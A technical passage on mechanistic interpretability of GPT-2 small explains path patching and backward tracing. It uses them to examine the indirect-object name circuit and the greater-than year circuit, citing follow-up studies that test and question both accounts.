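A has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of 0.5, for a total of 1.5. Ordinary patching gives only the total, so it can't distinguish this model from one in which A acts entirely through B. It also counts the route from A through B twice, so the ordinary effects of A, B and C (1.5, 0.5 and 2.0) sum to 4.0, although the whole score is 3.5.

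The meaning of "direct" differs between studies. Wang and colleagues let the MLP layers recompute in step 3, so they count a head's effect on the logits through MLP 11 as direct. Hanna and colleagues count that effect as indirect because they treat each MLP layer as a separate component. The direct effects in the two studies are therefore not comparable.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the method to any set of paths. They imagine copying each shared part of the model so that every path has its own copy of the input. For two layers f₀ and f₁ that each add to the stream, the output is:

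f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Numbering the copies gives:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

To test whether f₁ uses what f₀ writes, a researcher sets x₃ to the contrast prompt and the other three copies to the original. If the output barely changes, that path is unimportant for these prompts. Researchers can test a claim about many paths the same way, by using the contrast prompt in every path the claim leaves out.

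Steps 1 and 2 each take one run per pair of prompts, however many senders are tested. Steps 3 and 4 together add two runs per sender, or one if the receiver is the final stream, because step 3 then already gives the logits. Testing all 144 heads against the logits therefore takes 146 runs per pair. Wang and colleagues averaged over more than 200 pairs, so they needed at least 29,200 runs. Hanna and colleagues tested all 156 components on 490 prompts, which took 76,440 patched runs for this stage alone. They used so few prompts because of the amount of computation required.

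### Tracing backwards from the logits

Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with large pieces, such as the whole residual stream at one layer and position, and moving to single components and then to paths. Wang and colleagues found it easiest to trace those paths backwards from the output:

1. Patch the direct path from each component to the final stream at the last position, and keep the components with the largest effects.
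2. For each head kept, patch the paths from earlier components separately into its query, at the position where it writes, and into its keys and its values, at the positions it attends to.
3. For each MLP layer kept, patch the paths into its single input, at the same position.
4. Repeat with the newly found components until the remaining paths lead back to the embeddings.

At each stage the researcher measures the effect on the final score, not on the receiver.

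A little reasoning can save many runs in step 2. The heads that Wang and colleagues found in step 1 attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy it. Their values seemed to contain just the name. Their keys at "Mary" were unlikely to contain much about the task, because information only flows forward and the second "John" comes after "Mary". So they patched the paths into the queries, which revealed another group of heads. The values mattered most for this second group, so they traced those next, at the position of the second "John".

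Hanna and colleagues directly compared the query, key and value inputs to the attention heads in the year task. Using contrast activations in the queries and keys reduced the circuit's performance by 15%, while using them in the values disrupted it entirely, so the researchers concentrated on the values.

MLP layers raise a different problem because one layer's output can reach the logits by several routes. MLP 10 affects the logits both directly and through MLP 11. To find which components act through MLP 10, Hanna and colleagues patched the paths from each tested component through MLP 10 and along both routes at once. Patching only the direct route would have understated the effects of the components that feed MLP 10.

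Researchers have no fixed rule for how large an effect a component must have for them to keep it. At one stage, Wang and colleagues kept eight heads whose effects exceeded 2%, and they called the choice arbitrary. Each stage starts from the components kept at the previous one, so when a head misses the cutoff, the search also misses any component that acts only through that head.

### Effects that depend on other components

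Backward tracing builds a circuit from effects measured one at a time. This works well if a component's effect stays the same when other components change, but single patches generally can't establish that. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose a test that uses four scores:

T = Y(both changed) − Y(only A changed) − Y(only B changed) + Y(neither changed)

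If the two effects add up, T is zero. In the OR example above it is 0 − 4 − 4 + 4 = −4, and in the AND example it is 0 − 0 − 0 + 4 = 4. When B is downstream of A, the researcher has to hold B at its original output to get the score for changing only A. Ordinary patching doesn't provide that score because it lets B recompute.

The gap grows with the number of components. Kadu and colleagues consider an idealised case where the connections are linear and the score can be any cubic polynomial in the components' outputs. Single patches leave 3 of the polynomial's 10 dimensions undetermined with two components, and 40 of 56 with five.

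They ran the test on the name task, pairing the three main name-copying heads with the four heads that influence their queries. In the median run, changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size, although the largest single deviation in a run was typically 17.4%. The deviations were also small on 24 new prompts. The result supports adding these effects together. However, the researchers set the later head's output themselves, so they did not test how the earlier head changes what the later one writes, the connection that path patching had revealed.

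The effects of the main name-copying heads and their backups do not add up so neatly. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured a necessity effect of 0.14 for the main group and 0.74 for the backups, which makes the backups seem far more important. They then repeated the measurement while holding randomly chosen downstream heads at their original outputs, so those heads could not compensate. This time the effect was 1.16 for the main group and 0.60 for the backups.

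## A worked case with attention heads: which of two names comes next

Wang and colleagues traced the name task backwards from the logits with path patching, taking their contrast activations from the three-name prompts. They found 26 attention heads, which they believe carry out a simple procedure. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it is:

1. Find the names in the text so far (Mary, John, John).
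2. Drop any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that remains (Mary).

The model runs these steps from its early layers to its late ones, so a backward trace finds the last step first.

### The heads that write the name

The trace began with the direct path from each of the 144 heads to the logits at the final "to", the last position in the prompt. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowered the logit difference, so these heads normally push the model toward the right answer. Patching heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so they normally push the model away from that answer.

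Path patching shows that a head matters but not what it does. From the final "to", heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. This led Wang and colleagues to guess that these heads copy whichever name they attend to, and they tested the guess in two ways.

They first compared how much attention a head gave to a name with how strongly the head's output pointed towards that name's row in the output matrix, over 500 prompts. The correlation was above 0.81 for both "Mary" and "John". When one of these heads attends more to "John", it also raises the logit for "John" more.

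The other test, the copy score, examines what a head would write if it attended to a name completely, whatever its actual attention pattern:

1. Take the residual stream at a name's position, just after MLP 0.
2. Multiply it by the head's OV matrix.
3. Apply the final layer normalisation and the output matrix to get logits.
4. Count a success if the name is among the five tokens with the highest logits.

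The copy score is the share of successes over 1,000 samples. All three heads, which Wang and colleagues call name mover heads, scored above 95%, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The high scores show that the copying is built into the heads' weights and works for names in general. However, because the test starts from the stream after MLP 0, it doesn't show what that layer does to the name.

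Heads 10.7 and 11.10 also attend to names, but they lower the logit of the name they attend to. Reversing the sign of the OV matrix gives them a copy score of 98%, compared with 12% for an average head. Wang and colleagues call them negative name mover heads and speculate that these heads make the model's predictions less confident, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

### The heads that steer attention

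The name movers can copy "John" as easily as "Mary", so the model's choice depends on where they attend. Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths from earlier heads into the name movers' queries. Four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) clearly affected the logit difference. Patching all four at once shifted the name movers' attention from "Mary" towards the first "John". Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the last clause. When the circuit runs alone, its average logit difference is about 3.1, which falls to 0.24 without these four heads.

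The steering heads at the final "to" give the second "John" 51% of their attention on average. They write information from there into the stream at "to", where the name movers form their queries. This information could take two forms. A token signal would identify the name to avoid, "John", while a position signal would identify the place to avoid, the second name in the opening clause, whatever that name is. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) paraphrases the position signal as "Don't attend to the name in first/second position".

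On an ordinary prompt, both signals steer attention away from the first "John", so we can't tell which one the model uses. Wang and colleagues separated them by varying the repeated name and its position independently. They ran the model on the original prompt, replaced the outputs of all four steering heads with their outputs on another prompt, and recomputed everything that came later in the model. The first column below lists the names in that other prompt, in order.

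| Names in the other prompt | Token signal | Position signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Alice, Bob … Bob | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| Bob, Alice … Bob | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

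In the fourth row, the two signals conflict. The token signal still points away from "John", but the position signal now points away from the first name, which is "Mary" in the original prompt. The score is negative, so the model ranks "John" above "Mary", and the position signal outweighs the token signal. The signals also conflict in the third row, where the token signal points away from "Mary" and the position signal is correct, and the model still ranks "Mary" higher.

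The two effects roughly add up. Let position be 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed. Let token be 1 if the token signal is original, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed. Then:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × token

The average error is about 7% of the original logit difference. All six measured values are higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average, so adding a constant would make the fit even closer.

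*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, repeated the experiment on a new set of prompts and found weights of 2.005 for position and 0.768 for token, with a constant of 0.048. It also tested which of the four heads carry each signal by swapping the outputs of every subset of heads and comparing the results with the formula's predictions. For position, the best match was heads 7.3, 7.9 and 8.6 together, with a mean squared error of 2.45. For token, the benchmark chose head 8.10, with an error of 2.82, but the choice is uncertain because head 7.9 alone had a slightly lower error of 2.80. Both errors fell when the benchmark matched the signals to directions within the heads' outputs rather than whole heads, which suggests that individual heads carry some of each signal.

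Wang and colleagues could not determine exactly what the position signal encodes. When they replaced the steering heads' outputs with those from prompts that had a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences of "John", the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after). The signal therefore doesn't depend on absolute position. They guessed that it encodes the distance between the two occurrences, but a companion post to the paper, *some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, describes the evidence as slight. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) later found that the signal depends on whether the repeated name came before or after the word "and".

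### What the name movers look for

Wang and colleagues did not trace the name movers' keys, because nothing computed at "Mary" can depend on which name is repeated later. But the residual stream at "Mary" can still encode whether it is the first or second of the two names, which is useful once a later head has computed which of the two positions to avoid.

*Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) found such a key for prompts that begin "When John and Mary", where the correct name comes second. The name movers match a feature that marks that name as the second of two consecutive entities.

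In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) took 3,000 name-task prompts and traced a separate circuit for each one that the model completed correctly. The circuits in GPT-2 small fell into two groups according to the order of the names, and which of the 15 templates a prompt used made little difference. Head 9.9 was in the typical circuit of both groups, but the signals that shaped its query differed so much between the groups that their cosine similarity was negative.

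When the right name comes second, as in "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. Head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, head 9.9 relies on more general cues about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive.

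The original account averages over both orders of the names. It identifies heads that matter in general, but it describes one mechanism, although the model seems to have two variants of it.

### The heads that detect the repetition

The steering heads attend to the second "John" but pass on information about the position of the first. An earlier head must therefore have brought that information to the second "John". When Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the steering heads' values, four heads had a significant effect:

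- **Heads 0.1 and 3.0** attend from the second "John" to the first. Wang and colleagues call them duplicate token heads. On repeated sequences of random tokens, these heads are among the three that attend most strongly to the previous occurrence of the current token.
- **Heads 5.5 and 6.9** attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first "John". These are the induction heads that Wang and colleagues also tested on random tokens.

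The induction heads attend to "went" because of their keys at that position, which depend on the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. A search for heads that affect the induction heads through their queries found no significant effect.

The duplicate token heads and the induction heads find the earlier "John" by different routes, and where both attend depends on its position. Wang and colleagues suspected that both groups supply the position signal, so they replaced the heads' outputs with those from prompts in which the position was reversed. This lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the steering heads themselves. With outputs from prompts that had a different repeated name in the same place, the drop was less than 8% as large. These heads therefore supply most of the position signal and very little of the token signal. The steering heads can probably get the token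 signal directly from the stream, because the name is already present there at the second "John".

The researchers nearly missed the importance of this stage. According to the companion post, they first ablated heads using averages over other name-task prompts. This had little effect for the duplicate token and induction heads, because those averages still contained the information that a name was repeated. The researchers therefore switched to the three-name prompts.

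Three more heads help the right answer through the steering heads' keys, but their attention patterns are less clear. Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also to words in between. Head 5.8 gives "went" more attention than any other token except the first in the prompt, but less than 10%. Head 5.9 attends to "went" and also to tokens before the first "John". Wang and colleagues call 0.10 a fuzzy duplicate token head and the other two fuzzy induction heads. They think all three amplify the position signal. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 help the right answer through the steering heads' values but hurt it through their keys.

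Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, checked these connections without patching or contrast prompts. They split each head's QK matrix into 64 simple pieces, which makes the attention score between two positions a sum of 64 terms. Usually 20 or fewer of these terms, and often only two or three, account for the score, while the others roughly cancel out. Using only one run per prompt, Franco and Crovella then measured how much each earlier head had written along the directions that these few terms read. On 256 name-task prompts, the method generally picked out a small number of earlier heads for each later one, including heads already known to work with it. This agreement is useful evidence because the method changes nothing in the model, whereas patching can cause other parts of the model to compensate.

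### The full circuit

The table below lists all 26 heads, with positions from the example prompt. An asterisk marks the fuzzy heads.

| Class | Heads | Writes at | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" | records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10*, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | records the repetition and where the first "John" is |
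| Induction | 5.5, 5.8*, 5.9*, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" | records the same, using the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition (steering) | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
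| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies | takes over copying if a researcher removes the name movers |

These are 18% of the model's heads. But each head is in the circuit at one position only, so the circuit contains just 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. (The abstract on the Wang and colleagues conference page gives 28 heads, while the paper itself gives 26.)

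The class names are the researchers' interpretations of what the heads do on these prompts. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 could work out such roles. They gave it the 18 heads outside the backup class and the circuits from five other studies. The agent designed its own prompts and patching experiments, using about 14 tool calls per component. Its descriptions matched the published ones fairly well.

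Haklay and colleagues warn against treating this agreement as independent confirmation, because the underlying model showed signs of having memorised the published findings for at least one of the tasks and could guess others from superficial cues. Some published labels also turned out to be doubtful. Earlier researchers studying the name task in Pythia-160M, another small language model, had labelled head 2.6 a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. Wang and colleagues ran this kind of check on random tokens for several of their classes, and their previous-token heads passed. Head 0.10 did not behave like a duplicate token head on random tokens. In web text, it mostly attends to the current token, but it attends to the earlier occurrence when that token is a repeated name.

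### What the account leaves unexplained

All 26 components are attention heads, although the model can't do the task without its MLP layers. Wang and colleagues ablated each MLP layer in turn. Without MLP 0, the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. Ablating any one of the other eleven made little difference, but ablating all eleven together lowered the logit difference to −1.1. The later MLP layers therefore matter collectively, but this result doesn't show what they contribute. They might do something specific to the name task, or ablating all eleven might change the stream so much that the heads no longer work properly.

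In a comment on the companion post, one of the researchers described a further test using causal scrubbing, which replaces whatever a hypothesis treats as irrelevant with activations from other prompts. The average logit difference was 1.85, about half the original, when every path in the circuit could pass through MLP layers, but only 0.83, or 22% of the original, when the test kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit. The results varied widely between prompts, but they suggest that some of the information passed between heads goes through MLP layers.

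Franco and colleagues have since identified one likely contribution from the MLPs. In their traces, MLPs 0, 1, 2, 7 and 8 mark the correct name as a proper noun. The final "to" carries a matching signal, which increases the attention that heads 9.9 and 10.0 give to the name. This would help the name movers attend to a name rather than to "store", but it doesn't distinguish "Mary" from "John". The interpretation also relies on the same machine-written descriptions as their account of the two name orders.

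Another gap is what makes the steering heads attend from the final "to" to the second "John". Path patching found no head with a significant direct effect on their queries, while several heads affected their keys, some helping and some hurting. In the companion post, the researchers describe this as a distributed behaviour, in which many components each contribute a little. Backward tracing works poorly here because it keeps only the components with large individual effects.

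It is also unclear how the induction heads' output encodes the position of the first "John"; Wang and colleagues did not investigate this. By the definition in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), an induction head at the second "John" would raise the logit of "went", which does not help choose between two names. In this circuit, the steering heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John".

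They also ran out of time to check whether the QK matrix of the duplicate token heads responds to a match between two identical tokens, and whether the OV matrix copies information from the position embeddings. So the evidence that these heads detect repetition and pass on a position comes from attention patterns and patching, not from the weights.

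## A worked case with MLP layers: a year later than the first

In the year task, unlike the name task, GPT-2 small relies mainly on MLP layers to produce the answer. After "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", it assigns much higher probability to endings above 32 than to lower ones. Hanna and colleagues traced this behaviour to seven attention heads and four MLP layers. The heads move information about the start year to the end of the prompt, where the MLP layers raise the logits of later years.

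### Tracing back from the logits

Hanna and colleagues first patched the direct path from each of the 156 components to the logits at the last position, using contrast prompts whose start year ends in 01. Five components stood out: MLPs 8, 9, 10 and 11, and head 9.1, which is also involved in other tasks.

The last token is "17", so the MLP layers there must get the "32" from elsewhere. The researchers traced the inputs of each layer in turn, starting with the last:

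1. MLP 11 relies mostly on MLPs 8, 9 and 10.
2. MLP 10 relies mostly on MLPs 8 and 9.
3. MLP 9 relies mostly on MLP 8 and head 9.1.
4. MLP 8 relies on heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11.

Many of these heads also have a weak direct effect on the logits, so the circuit includes those connections too. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 are the induction heads from the name task.

The researchers then traced the heads' values back to the start of the model. At the position of "32", the values depend mostly on MLPs 0 to 3 and heads 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. MLP 0 doesn't rely on any head, so it probably gets the year directly from the token's embedding.

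Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, checked four of these claims without patching. Their method, UNPACK, uses a single run to divide the credit for a component's output among the earlier components that fed it. For each claim, they ranked everything upstream of the receiving component by credit and recorded the highest rank held by a component that Hanna and colleagues had named.

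| Claim | Median rank | Components ranked |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 9 relies on head 9.1 | 3.5 | 55 |
| MLP 8 relies on six heads | 2 | 60 |
| MLPs 9 to 11 rely on the circuit's earlier MLP layers | 2 | 47–55 |
| The seven heads get their values from MLPs 1 to 3 | 2 | 17–23 |

These rankings exclude the embedding and everything in layer 0, which would otherwise take most of the top places on any task. Counting only the best-placed member also favours large groups. The best of six components drawn at random from 60 would rank about ninth on average, so second place is good but not overwhelming support. Within that group, head 5.5 ranks 2nd and head 8.8 only 31st. The link from MLP 8 to MLP 11 is also weak, at 27th. But UNPACK measures how much a component contributes, not whether the model can do the task without it, so a low rank does not refute a patching result.

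### What each part writes

The seven heads attend from the last position to the start year, "32". Hanna and colleagues applied the logit lens to the heads' outputs and found that they raise "32" above every other token in the vocabulary, although "32" is itself a wrong answer. The plots label the two example heads 7.11 and 8.10, but the circuit lists 7.10 and 8.11, so the plot labels are probably wrong.

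The MLP layers turn the start year into a range of right answers. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the scores only of years after it. MLP 11 raises the scores of roughly the next fifty years, which in effect sets a maximum duration. MLP 8 visibly affects the score of the start year itself but doesn't favour later years.

MLP 8 matters mainly because later layers use its output. To show this, the researchers patched each layer's direct path to the logits separately from its paths through later MLP layers:

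| Layer | Drop from patching the direct path | Drop from patching the paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has no later layer to act through, so its effect is entirely direct. The percentages are not shares of a whole, since the direct drops for three layers already add up to 98% without MLP 11. Patching a layer from a 01 prompt also makes wrong endings more likely, so the score can fall below zero.

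Summaries of the circuit don't always distinguish these roles. Haklay and colleagues describe all four MLP layers as directly boosting the later years. They also list head 6.1 among the heads that identify the start year, although Hanna and colleagues found that head only on a different prompt.

*Beyond Patching* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small concentrates number comparison in two attention heads, but that in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, it is spread across five heads and the MLPs in layers 10 and 11. The GPT-2 small finding is hard to reconcile with a 56% drop from patching one path out of MLP 10. The paper distinguishes components that serve one family of tasks from those that serve several, so it may have left out MLP layers that GPT-2 small also uses for other kinds of tasks. The patching result is more direct evidence about the year task.

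*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) studies MLP 11 on ordinary text and does not test prompts about years, so it is less informative about the year task. Balogh identifies 27 neurons that seem to track when the layer should correct a prediction, and leaves about 3,040 unexplained. Setting the most prominent of the 27 to zero changes perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by less than 0.1%. That neuron may therefore reflect the layer's behaviour without controlling it.

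### Testing the circuit

To test the whole circuit, Hanna and colleagues let the original prompt reach the logits only along the circuit's connections and fed the 01 prompt into everything else. The probability difference was 72.7%, compared with 81.7% for the full model. They report this as 89.5% of the full model's difference, though the rounded figures give 89.0%. Extending the circuit back to the embeddings lowered the probability difference to 71.5%.

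Cutoff sharpness was 6.0% in the full model, 8% in the circuit and 10.5% in the extended version. The circuit should reproduce the full model, so the sharper cutoff is a mismatch, even though it looks like an improvement. Something outside the circuit apparently softens the cutoff.

The reverse test fed the 01 prompt into the circuit and the original prompt into the rest of the model. The score fell to −36.6%, so wrong endings received more probability than right ones. This is close to the −40.3% that O'Neill and Bui (2024) got in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads with outputs from contrast prompts, which left no head with the right information.

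Other circuits of similar size and location did very badly if they shared either no heads or no MLP layers with the original. Once at least one complete path from the input through a head and an MLP layer to the logits was intact, each additional shared component improved the score, and MLP layers helped most.

O'Neill and Bui also tested the published heads on their own prompts. Keeping these heads and replacing the others gave 71.3%, compared with 77.0% for the full model. A set of 40 heads that they selected reached 76.5%, so the published list probably omits some heads that help a little. This experiment doesn't test the choice of MLP layers, because it left all twelve in place.

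An average can also hide prompts on which the circuit fails. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the worst cases among a million pairings of an original and a contrast prompt. The KL divergence between the year circuit's predictions and the model's averaged 2.09 and never exceeded 5.31. The name-task circuit did much worse, with an average of 5.15 and a maximum of 14.64. Even in the year circuit's ten worst cases, its most likely ending matched the model's. These cases paired a very late start year, such as 94, with a very early one in the contrast prompt. The model then allows only a handful of endings, while the parts outside the circuit favour almost every ending.

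Still, an average of 2.09 is far from a close match. The probability difference is a looser measure because it ignores how the model spreads probability among the right endings. The pairings were also harder than the ones Hanna and colleagues used, since the contrast prompt could have a different noun and century.

The ACDC algorithm later rediscovered the circuit, which also survives in a distilled version of the model.

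### Inside MLP 10

MLP 10 has the largest reported direct effect, so Hanna and colleagues examined its 3,072 neurons. Each neuron has a fixed vector of output weights, which the output matrix turns into a fixed list of logits, one for each token. The neuron's activation, which depends on the prompt, only scales this list. A change in activation can therefore strengthen or weaken the neuron's effect on the same endings, but it can't move the cutoff from 32 to 57.

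Several neurons together can, as the table shows with a made-up example of three neurons and four possible endings. The left half gives each neuron's fixed output, and the right half gives its activation for three start years.

| Neuron | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | Start 30 | Start 50 | Start 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

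Multiplying each output by its activation and adding the results gives:

| Start year | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| 70 | −2 | −1 | −2 | 2 |

The total is positive for every ending after the start year and negative for every earlier one, so the cutoff moves with the start year, even though none of the neurons compares two numbers. Neuron A always favours late endings. B adds support for 40 and 60 when the start year is early, and C removes support for 60 when the start year is late.

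The real neurons look much like this. When Hanna and colleagues patched each neuron's direct path to the logits, most had almost no effect. The fourth most important neuron raises the logits of late endings whatever the start year. The third contributes nothing for start years from about 10 to 50 but has a distinct pattern for the others. The tenth lowers the logits of all endings when the start year is among the last ten or so, when few endings are correct.

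The sum of the top ten neurons gives a rough version of greater-than. With the top 100 or 200, the sum rises consistently between the start year and the year after it. A sharp cutoff should take many neurons, because giving each of the 97 start years from 02 to 98 its own step of equal height requires 97 linearly independent rows of logits. A sum of fixed patterns needs at least 97 neurons to produce those rows, but far fewer to approximate the cutoff.

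The logit lens leaves out the final layer normalisation, which could distort these patterns. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis by patching the neurons and recording the change in the actual logits. The patterns were the same apart from their scale.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes the same layer with fewer units. A transcoder is a wider replacement for an MLP layer. It is trained to imitate the layer's output while using only a few of its own units, called features, at a time. The study used all 100 prompts of the form "The war lasted from 17YY to 17". It ranked the features by how much their activations varied across the prompts and set all but the top few to zero.

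A handful of transcoder features recovered most of the model's score, and it took many more neurons to match them. The three most variable features respond to start years in certain ranges and raise the endings that come after those years. Head 9.1 carries the two-digit number to these features, which supports the head's place in the circuit. Adding the 24th feature, which raises all endings about equally, made the score drop sharply, and the score improved again when that feature was removed. Even the complete transcoder didn't perform as well as the original layer.

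It is uncertain whether these features are real parts of MLP 10. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for newer models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. In late layers, features that closely match a single neuron accounted for about half or more of all feature activity. The remaining features varied more between transcoders trained from different random starts, which suggests that many reflect the training run more than the model. The study did not include GPT-2 small, whose MLP layers have a simpler design. One could test this for MLP 10 by training several transcoders on it and checking whether the year features recur.

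Another result hints that these units respond to years in general. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) ranked 9,208 units from the output matrices of the model's MLP layers by their importance for the year task. It then found the Wikipedia passages that most strongly activated a few of the top units. Two units from layer 10 responded to numbers and years, as in "published in 1758", and one from layer 8 responded to quantities. A language model wrote these descriptions from 20 passages per unit, so they are suggestive at best.

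### The failed test of ordered years

The inputs to the MLP layers at first seemed to explain how the comparison works. Hanna and colleagues plotted the inputs to MLP 8 for 97 prompts, one for each start year, along the two directions in which they vary most. The points formed a curve with the years in order. The output of head 7.10 had the same structure, but the output of head 7.8, which is not in the circuit, did not. The embeddings of the two-digit tokens are already roughly in order, except that 02 to 09 form a separate cluster, so the heads could be copying this order.

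An MLP layer could use such a curve to compare years, but two tests failed to show that GPT-2 small does. Ablating the two plotted directions had little effect on the probability difference. The researchers then applied LEACE, a method that erases whatever a linear classifier could use to recover the start year, to the heads' output. The probability difference fell from 81.7% to 64.7%. They call this drop slight, but it is about a fifth of the original value, so the erased information probably has some use, though most of the performance remained without it. The MLP layers may read the year in a form that linear erasure leaves intact, or get it by another route.

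### Where else the model uses the circuit

Hanna and colleagues tested the circuit on three related prompts that also call for a later number. The table gives the share of the model's performance that remained when they ablated every connection outside the original circuit.

| Prompt | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17" | 98.8% |
| "The price of that necklace ranges from $ 17YY to $ 17" | 88.9% |
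| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17" | 67.8% |

The paper's appendix reports that the first two are above 90%, which is inconsistent with the 88.9%. On the list of years, the model also uses MLP 7 and heads 6.1 and 7.11. Adding these to the circuit raised the share to 90.3%. The circuit therefore works beyond its original template, but the model may use other components when the format changes.

GPT-2 small also uses the circuit on prompts where it should predict a smaller number. The original circuit recovers over 90% of the model's mistaken preference for later years after "The war ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17". The same happens with "The war lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7", although years BC count down. On both prompts, corrupting the circuit improves the model's answers.

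On other prompts, the model fails to use the circuit when it would help. Given "17YY is smaller than 17", it repeats the start year and relies on an entirely different set of heads and MLP layers. It also doesn't use the circuit for a descending list of years, where its predictions spread almost evenly on both sides of the last year, or for "1695, 1697, 1699, 1701, 1703, 17", where it often predicts 04 instead of 05. Whether the circuit becomes active seems to depend more on a prompt's wording and layout than on the arithmetic.

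### Lookup or comparison

These results leave open whether the circuit compares numbers or looks up memorised answers. If it looks up answers, the heads would deliver "32" and the MLP layers would make a stored set of endings for it more likely. A comparison would use the sizes of the two numbers, and the same mechanism could presumably also handle "less than".

Hanna and colleagues place GPT-2 small somewhere between memorisation and a general ability. They count the failed test of ordered years and the model's trouble with "smaller than" as evidence against a general ability. But the model does more than recall exact sentences: it recognises many situations that call for a later number, finds the right number to start from, and activates a dedicated mechanism. Accuracy on the task can't decide the question, because there are only about a hundred two-digit endings and nearly every one could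 have appeared as a start year in the training text.

The neurons in MLP 10 fit the lookup reading better, provided the table's entries cover overlapping ranges of years instead of single years. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) found something similar, which it calls a "bag of heuristics", in how language models do arithmetic. It describes one neuron that promotes numbers such as 5, 05 and 005, and classifies it by the digit pattern and range of the result. Many such neurons together promote the right answer, although none carries out the calculation.

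A much larger model does seem to compare numbers. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (Hindupur, Orgad et al., 2026) studies how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". One attention head copies the first number to the position of the second, where the model stores the size of each number along a separate direction. Unlike the ordered years in GPT-2 small, these directions passed a causal test. Changing an activation along them changed the model's choice of the larger number as predicted.

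Two MLP layers then do the comparison. Neurons in the first respond to limited ranges of the two numbers, and neurons in the second combine these responses into a signal that covers the whole range and indicates which number is larger. When the researchers froze twelve of these neurons, changes along the number directions had much less effect on the answer.

The first of these steps resembles the partial patterns in MLP 10. The second has no counterpart among the neurons Hanna and colleagues describe, possibly partly because the tasks differ. The Qwen prompt has two possible answers, so one neuron's activation can encode the choice, whereas the year task requires a different set of endings for every start year. Hindupur and colleagues tested mainly whether these directions are sufficient to change the answer, so Qwen may have other ways of comparing numbers.

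## From a list of parts to a tested algorithm

Patching shows that head 10.7 lowers the correct name's score on the name task, but not which rule the head follows. The label "negative name mover" only describes the head's behaviour on sentences about people like Mary and John. The head might suppress names, or the recipients of gifts, or any word the model is about to repeat. To choose between such rules, a researcher has to work out what each one predicts and run a test that could prove it wrong, preferably on inputs that weren't used to form the guess.

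### Reading a rule from the weights

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, argue that head 10.7 suppresses any word the model is about to repeat. Their account has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already appears in the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from "and" back to "love".
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

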